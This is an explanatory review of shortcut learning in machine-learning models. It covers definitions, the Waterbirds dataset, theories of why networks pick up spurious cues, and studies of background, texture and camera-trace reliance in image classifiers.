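# Shortcut learning in image and genomic models: finding spurious cues, removing them, and whether removal helps

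## What is a shortcut, and when is it a fault?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that a model relies on and that predicts the label (the answer the model must give for each input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph) in the collected data, but that is not part of the task the model's builders intended. If most cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a model can find most of them by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the collected data, which does not expose the shortcut because the cows in those photographs stand on grass too.

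Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that detected pneumonia well on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

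In this case, the signs of disease in the lungs are the core feature, the property of the input that defines the label under the intended task. The link between the token and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and the label that need not hold outside the collected data. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the input (its token is on the scan) and the label (its patients have pneumonia more or less often than average). The token becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it.

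### Clever Hans and the other names

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, 2026). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Machine learning researchers borrowed his name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines the effect as correct predictions from the "wrong" features, which standard validation does not catch. It also found the effect in models that learn without labels, where it came more from the structure of the model than from the data, so the term is slightly broader than "spurious correlation".

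Psychologists call shortcut learning "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. They proposed "shortcut learning" as the common name for such cases and for failures that machine learning researchers had studied under headings like "dataset bias". Researchers still use the older names. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats them as names for one problem and compares the fixes proposed under each.

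### Waterbirds, a worked example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an artificial data set called Waterbirds to study classifiers that rely on the background instead of the object. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto either a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

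The label here is waterbird or landbird, the cue is the background, and the core feature is the bird. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a cue value, which makes four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper on training methods, lists their sizes. The last column below gives the score of a rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds.

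| Group | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The rule correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is a cue-only baseline, a simple predictor whose only input is the suspected cue, and it measures how well that cue alone predicts the label.

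A matched test draws its examples in the same way as the training data, so the cue still works and the background rule would again score about 95%. A shifted test breaks, weakens or reverses the link between cue and label. The Waterbirds test set is shifted, because Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. The background rule is right on 2,897 of its 5,794 images, exactly 50%, while answering "landbird" every time would score 78%. If every waterbird were on land and every landbird on water, the background rule would score 0%.

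Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For a model $f$ and groups $g$,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big[f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\big].$$

This is 0% for the background rule, on the training set as well. The training average doesn't show it because the two groups on which the rule always fails contain only 240 images in total.

Trained networks do better than the background rule. Sagawa and colleagues gave a common image network standard training, which minimises average error over the training set (empirical risk minimisation). It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, so it was plainly using the bird to some extent. Although the test set was balanced, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the skewed training set, so the 97.3% estimates accuracy on a matched test. That is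 only slightly better than the 95% that the background rule would score on the same measure without using the bird at all.

### Where the definitions differ

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule and call the cue it relies on a "shortcut feature". They distinguish shortcuts from other rules by which tests each rule passes. In their example, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The pictures can be sorted by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures and pass a matched test, so the network had no evidence that shape was the intended rule. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

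*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation may come from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water, or from sampling, as when the only pictures with a photographer's signature happen to show waterbirds.

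The two accounts give the same answer for Waterbirds but can differ in other cases. Under the first, a rule counts as a shortcut only if someone runs, or at least imagines, a test that it fails. Under the second, relying on the signature is a shortcut even if every waterbird picture ever taken has one.

The preprint of *The Clever Hans Mirage*, by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), also requires that a spurious attribute be "non-predictive" of the label and that the same attribute value appear in more than one class. "Non-predictive" is an awkward word here, since the background in Waterbirds predicts the label 95% of the time. Presumably it means that the attribute does not determine the label. The taxonomy criticizes the same wording in an earlier survey by Ye and others, because a spurious correlation can be perfect. This criticism seems right. If Sagawa and colleagues had put every waterbird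 on water and every landbird on land, the background would still have been irrelevant to what makes a bird a waterbird. The shortcut would only have been harder to detect, because there would have been no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water to reveal it.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more mathematical definition, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition suits tasks in which the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. In Waterbirds, the background is the best-known example of a spurious feature, but the species determines the label, so the background adds no information when the bird is clearly visible, even in training. The background would meet the definition only when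 the bird is blurred or half hidden.

The meaning of "confounder" also varies. Many machine learning papers use it for the shortcut cue itself, but the 2024 taxonomy recommends keeping it for its meaning in causal analysis, a common cause of two things. In that sense, the confounder in Waterbirds is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. The hospital in the pneumonia case is a confounder only in a looser sense, a variable linked to both input and label, because being scanned there does not cause pneumonia.

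*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition in the field. Many papers manage without one. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 of them and sorted the reasons they give for calling a correlation spurious. In 44% the complaint was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

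These reasons can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For example, a model may use the background of a photograph to recognise waterbirds. The background is irrelevant to what a waterbird is, but whether relying on it will fail on new data depends on where people take the next photographs. The test of human likeness is unclear, since people also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks. Judged by harm, the shortcut is not a fault, because misclassifying a gull harms no one.

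### The intended task decides

So we cannot tell from the data alone whether a cue is a shortcut. If a conservation agency wanted to sort the Waterbirds pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one, even though the images would be the same and the labels nearly the same. The 2024 taxonomy uses the same example to make this point, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

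In medicine, the intended task can change between two uses of the same model. Jiang and colleagues mention that pathology models pick up known associations between disease subtypes and genetic markers. Suppose a model predicts from a tissue slide whether a tumour carries a certain mutation, a DNA change that a laboratory test can confirm, but has only learned to recognise the tumour's subtype. Suppose also that 60% of subtype A tumours carry the mutation, compared with 10% of subtype B. A hospital that can test only a limited number of tumours a week can reasonably use the model to send subtype A tumours to the laboratory first, provided the percentages hold at that hospital.

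If the hospital drops the laboratory test and treats patients based on the model's prediction alone, the subtype becomes a shortcut. The model predicts the mutation for every patient with subtype A and is wrong for four in ten of them. It also misses the one in ten patients with subtype B who carry the mutation. The model is as accurate as before, but the hospital now takes its prediction to mean that a tumour has the mutation, rather than that the patient belongs to a group worth testing first.

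### Overfitting, data leakage and unfairness

Other model failures can look like shortcuts but need different repairs. Overfitting is the easiest to distinguish from a shortcut, because a matched test detects it. A program that stored all 4,795 Waterbirds training images in a table would score 100% on them but could not classify new ones, so it would fail a matched test that the background rule passes. The two problems can also occur together. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but scored only 60% on its worst group at test time. Whatever it had learned from the rare examples did not carry over well to new ones.

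Data leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model through training or preprocessing. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal from case texts, some of which contain phrases that state or imply the outcome. Human annotators marked each test case as clean or leaky, and the difference in performance between the two sets, the "leakage gap", shows how much these phrases inflated the score. As its title indicates, the study treats this as shortcut learning, and the two categories do overlap. In practice, a leaked cue is missing when the model is put to use, since the text of an undecided case can't give away the ruling, whereas a cue such as the background in a photograph of a duck is still present in new images, even if it misleads.

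Unfairness to a demographic group does not always involve a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues cite commercial models that predict patients' health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill they are. Minority patients with poorer access to care cost less than other patients who are equally ill, so these models put them at a disadvantage. Such a model can predict cost accurately from sensible inputs and still be unfair, because the fault is in the choice of label. Removing a cue would not fix it. In other cases, unfairness and a shortcut occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that favoured men. Deleting applicants' names did not help, because the names of women's colleges still revealed gender.

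### The genomic vocabulary

All of these terms also apply to models trained on DNA, but the core feature is harder to identify. Sagawa and colleagues had an outline of every bird, whereas researchers often don't know in advance which letters in a genome matter, and may be training the model to find out.

A DNA sequence is written in four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into a related molecule, RNA. In the best-known cases, the RNA carries instructions for making a protein. A variant is a place where the sequences of individuals differ, often by a single letter.

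A genetic marker is a variant at a known position that researchers use to track the DNA around it. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, so a marker can predict a trait without affecting it. Researchers can also use markers to tell who is related to whom. Ancestry is a common confounder because relatives share thousands of markers and often a diet or climate too.

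A regulatory region is a stretch of DNA that controls when and how strongly a gene is active, largely through short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Cells keep most of their DNA tightly packed, but active regulatory regions tend to lie open. Researchers find the open stretches with an accessibility measurement, in which they add an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA and count the cuts at each position. Enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, which is called enzyme bias, so the counts depend partly on the enzyme as well as on how open the DNA is. A sequence-to-function model is a network that predicts a measured activity, such as accessibility, from the DNA sequence.

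GC content is the share of bases in a sequence that are G or C. The GC content of GGCATC is four out of six, or 67%. In humans, the regulatory regions at the start of genes are often rich in G and C, so counting these letters can identify many of them without any knowledge of the patterns that proteins bind.

Homology is similarity between sequences due to shared ancestry, as between the human and mouse versions of a gene, or between two copies of a gene created by an ancient duplication in one genome. If one of these related sequences is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can score well by recalling the training sequence, which is a form of data leakage.

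A batch effect is a measurement difference that comes from the laboratory, the machine or the date rather than from biology. If one laboratory processed all the patients in a study and another processed all the healthy volunteers, the batch effect would predict the diagnosis perfectly. Jiang and colleagues report such effects in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a very large store of tumour data. Deep networks could easily identify which site submitted a sample, even after the usual steps to even out differences between samples, and the team reports that these site signatures bias the accuracy of models that researchers train for other tasks.

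## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts?

Any feature that predicts the label can help a network lower its training error, even if it isn't part of the task. Networks trained on Waterbirds rely heavily on the background, even though the bird predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain such cases with two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

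A feature can be highly available because its values are large, because it appears in many parts of the input, or because a simple computation recovers it. For example, the background of a bird photograph often covers more pixels than the bird. In genomic data, relatedness is highly available because thousands of markers carry information about it.

### Testing availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set each feature's reliability and availability separately. Each example started as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and the sign of each number indicated the class with a chosen reliability. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. Raising the shortcut's factor made the shortcut more available without changing its reliability.

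Some use of the shortcut is reasonable in such data, because when both features are noisy, the best guess may draw on both. So the team compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which they found with a classical method called linear discriminant analysis. They gave both classifiers 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers and measured how closely the answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature. They called this "reliance" and defined

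$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally reliable but more available, the networks over-relied on it. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, they over-relied on it even when it was correct only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, had little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

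The same thing happened with images. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds images, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, blanking out parts of the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on these birds. This is good evidence that availability affects which cues a network uses, because the backgrounds being compared were equally predictive.

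They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that linear units produce no availability bias and that ReLU units (a common nonlinear kind, which set negative values to zero) do. If $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is a number that grows with its predictivity, the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

gives the direction of the bias. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, which is always the result when the two are equally predictive. The proof relies on very wide networks and an approximation, and the effect appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. It therefore supports the direction of the bias but says little about its size in practice.

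### Two features and one gradient step

A linear classifier may rely heavily on a shortcut early in training, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $x_1$ always equals $y$, while the cue $x_2$ equals $5y$ in 95% of examples and $-5y$ in the rest. The classifier predicts the sign of the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training starts from $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and lowers the average logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

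At zero weights, every example pulls on each weight with half the strength of its feature. After one step of size $\eta$, the weights are

$$w_1 = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5\eta, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 5\,(0.95 - 0.05) = 2.25\eta.$$

The core feature now contributes $0.5\eta$ to the score and the cue contributes $5 \times 2.25\eta = 11.25\eta$, which is 22.5 times as much. The cue's size counts twice, once in the gradient and once in the score. When the cue is misleading, $ys = 0.5\eta - 11.25\eta = -10.75\eta$, so the classifier misclassifies the example. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as a cue-only baseline's.

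Longer training corrects this. The examples with a misleading cue still have a high loss, so they lower $w_2$ and raise $w_1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the core feature overtakes the cue after a little over 200 steps, and from then on the classifier gets every example right. The core feature's contribution keeps growing while the cue's contribution levels off at about 1.5, so the cue's share of the score shrinks towards zero.

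This agrees with a theorem that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) cite in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, a linear network trained by gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here, the smallest weights that satisfy $w_1 + 5w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 - 5w_2 \ge 1$ are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the classifier ignores the cue. The linear networks that Hermann and colleagues tested had presumably also trained long enough for any early advantage to fade.

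In practice, training may stop too early. In the example, accuracy stays at 95% for roughly the first 200 steps, and a developer who stops training when accuracy levels off will keep the shortcut.

Noise in the core feature can make a model keep relying on the shortcut however long it trains. Suppose the core feature is right only 90% of the time, the cue is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. No linear boundary then separates the classes, so the weights settle at finite values. With the optimal weights, each feature contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for the core feature and $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ for the cue. The classifier therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree. It has no shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure, because it is optimal for the training data, but it will still fail a shifted test.

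Memorised exceptions have a similar effect even when the core feature is perfect. For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, 50 of them with a misleading cue, and each example might have a private feature of size 100 that no other example has, such as the exact arrangement of leaves in a photograph. The maximum-margin classifier then gets a contribution of about 0.62 from the cue and only 0.04 from the core feature, and it uses the private features to classify the 50 exceptions correctly. It makes no training errors but misclassifies every new example with a misleading cue. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds showed the same pattern.

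### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

In the two-feature example, the gradient on the core weight shrinks from 0.5 at the first step to about 0.1 within ten steps. The cue already gives the right answer for 95% of the examples, so their loss is low and they hardly affect the weights any more. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", because learning frequent features reduces the gradient for rarer ones. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, so modeling the core feature would still lower its loss.

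Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, trained with cross-entropy (the general form of the logistic loss).

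Another test of the idea used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour usually matches the label in training but usually contradicts it in the test. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming ever more confident based on colour alone, raised this to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the digit shapes, as the theory predicts.

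However, the low score of standard training is weak evidence for starvation. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% to 90% of the time in training. Even the optimal classifier for the training data would therefore follow colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings with access to the test environment, as they acknowledge.

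Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is low for one class and high for the other. It needs six if the feature's values fall into seven separate intervals that alternate between the classes.

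To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled the values of one or more features among the test examples. When simple and complex features were all perfectly predictive, shuffling the simple one reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed nothing. The researchers also joined images of handwritten digits to photographs, pairing every zero with a car and every one with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

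One of their experiments closely resembles the two-feature example. The simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, but small networks relied only on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had probably memorised most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not help.

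Gradient starvation and simplicity bias both predict that a network will neglect a useful core feature, but for different reasons. In the two-feature example, each feature needs only one cut, so only gradient starvation predicts that the network will favour the cue. The formal version of starvation depends on the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared-error loss avoids it, but Hermann and colleagues still found shortcut bias when they trained with squared error, so starvation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hermann and colleagues also point out that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes predictivity with availability.

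Much of this evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers can define each feature exactly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted this reliance on artificial data in earlier demonstrations and defined simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks in which the shortcut arises because some clusters of examples outnumber others. They found that the shortcut still has a large influence after training because examples vary within each cluster, and that controlling the margin does not remove this influence. ResNet-18 behaved similarly in their experiments.

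### A game between training examples

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats each training example as a player whose strategy is to pull the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Each example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Under the paper's assumptions, every example ends up pulling towards the shortcut when the network trains on all examples at once, but towards the core feature when it trains on small random batches.

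The paper also proposes a measure of shortcut bias based on pairs of examples. If the labels always follow the core feature, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same cue, different core}) + \Pr(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different cue, same core})\Big].$$

On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background scores 1, and a rule that uses only the bird scores 0. Unlike Hermann and colleagues' measure, this one counts any reliance on the cue as bias, even where the optimal classifier would use it. It also requires a core feature that always predicts the correct label.

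The game rests on strong assumptions, including that separate parts of the network handle the two features from early in training. The experiments use only Colored MNIST. Training in batches of 128 raised accuracy from 97.1% to 98.1%, but this was on a matched test, where colour still predicts the label, so the gain is weak evidence about the shortcut. Better evidence comes from the examples' gradients, which still grouped by colour after full-batch training but by digit after small-batch training. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, although the noise carried no information about the label.

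### Does the architecture matter?

Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, whereas vision transformers cut it into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared these two architectures and fully connected networks by adding a small white square to each training image at a position that depended on its class. On test images without the square, accuracy fell least for convolutional networks, more for fully connected networks, and most for vision transformers.

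This two-page student abstract contradicts itself. According to its summary, transformers without positional encodings (signals that mark where each patch came from) relied on the shortcuts most, but according to its results, transformers with them did. The results are more plausible for this cue, because a transformer without the encodings has little way to tell where the square is. A shortcut based on position tests how available position is to each network, so a cue based on texture or colour might produce a different ranking.

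Suhail and colleagues also found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the shortcut. Larger steps usually make training noisier, so this is hard to reconcile with the game theory account, in which noisier optimisation favours the core feature. But the data differ in an important way, since the white square matched the class in every training image.

The effect of architecture is also hard to separate from that of training. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the method used to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, a very large photo collection, significantly changed how much it relied on features outside the object. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares models within families because the families differ in both their built-in tendencies and the scale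 of their pretraining.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) trained copies of convolutional networks and vision transformers on data with and without a shortcut, then measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. Layers throughout the network contributed. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lost core features useful on clean data. The pattern varied with both the data set and the architecture, which led Tsoy to doubt that one fix would work for every network.

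## Which shortcuts do image classifiers use?

Image classifiers can rely on cues from the scene around an object, the object's surface, the camera, a hospital's routines, or a patient's traits. The source of a cue largely determines whether a person looking at the image could notice it.

### Backgrounds and neighbouring objects

Ordinary photographs contain the same kind of background cue as the artificial Waterbirds dataset. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified about 40% to 50% of the intact photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. Like any cue-only baseline, this shows that the background predicts the label, but not that a network trained on whole photographs uses it.

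To test that, they pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, the "background gap", comes from the class information in the background. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, after training on all of ImageNet or only on the nine classes.

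| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes lost more than twice as much accuracy when the background no longer matched the object. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

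For 87.5% of the objects, the team also found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure doesn't show how often backgrounds in ordinary photographs mislead networks. They also estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images. This is probably too high, because it includes every image that a network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. Some of those errors may have occurred because the new background misled the network, not because the original one was missing.

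Recent models still rely on backgrounds, although more accurate networks tended to have smaller background gaps. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted other objects onto the resulting 1,137 backgrounds. The pasted objects' classes ranged from very similar to the original object's to very dissimilar, and accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the model. Accuracy also fell in this way for CLIP, a widely used vision-language model.

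When the object was removed from an image and the background filled in, six representative models still predicted the correct class out of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

The smooth decline depends on how Bersch and colleagues measured similarity. They compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class, so two classes count as similar if classifiers treat them as similar. When they measured similarity by word meaning instead, the curves looked quite different. Some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature, even gave higher accuracy with dissimilar objects. The result is good evidence that current models use backgrounds, but it doesn't support a general rule that stranger scenes are harder.

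In one vision transformer, some errors occurred even though many image patches still indicated the right object, so the network had extracted the core feature but failed to use it. However, in most of the additional errors at large distances, few patches indicated the object at all.

Other objects in a picture can mislead a classifier just as a background can. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) report in *Invisible Shortcuts* that freight cars in ImageNet tend to appear with graffiti, and that photographs of cardboard boxes in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, often have watermarks. Models trained on such data typically predict the object's label even when an image contains only the accompanying cue.

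### Texture in place of shape

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) do too. They made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

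The same architecture can also learn to rely on shape. When the team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the network followed the shape 81% of the time.

If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

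The shape bias score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right therefore has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also found that the score depends on which answers the test allows. With the full list of classes, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

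The images have problems too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, so people often couldn't tell which texture they were looking at. The editing method also spread the texture over the background, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of availability.

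In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut each image into a few large squares and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape, or used smaller squares to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture and converted images to grey to remove colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

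| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling small squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy much further.

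Comparing the results within a column is safer. When texture was weaker, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the model depended on texture more than people do. Modern training narrowed this difference, and CLIP came closest to people. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since modern training includes image edits that resemble the shuffling.

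Some current models rely less on texture than earlier ones did, but they still use it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, and that training guided by language shifted them towards shape. Language does not remove every shortcut, since CLIP still depends on backgrounds.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. An elephant's skin texture is part of the animal, unlike the grass behind it. When Burgert and colleagues weakened texture, networks lost far more accuracy on aerial and satellite images, where a class may be a type of field or housing, than on ordinary photographs. For such classes, texture may well be the core feature.

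### Cameras, file formats and scanners

A photograph also carries traces of the equipment that produced it and of later processing. For example, the JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail, and different quality settings leave slightly different patterns in the pixels that people rarely notice.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers how they had processed the image. For vision-language encoders, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression they had used, compared with 17% for guessing.

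Predicting the camera is harder to interpret, because people photograph different things with different cameras. The team therefore masked 95% of each image to hide its subject. The classifier still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy for every vision-language encoder, and over 30% for some. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

An encoder can contain this information without it affecting predictions. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by finding the most similar training photographs. In one condition, the training photographs of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test photograph. In the other, the training photographs of all the wrong classes did. The object was the same in both conditions, so any change in accuracy came from the processing.

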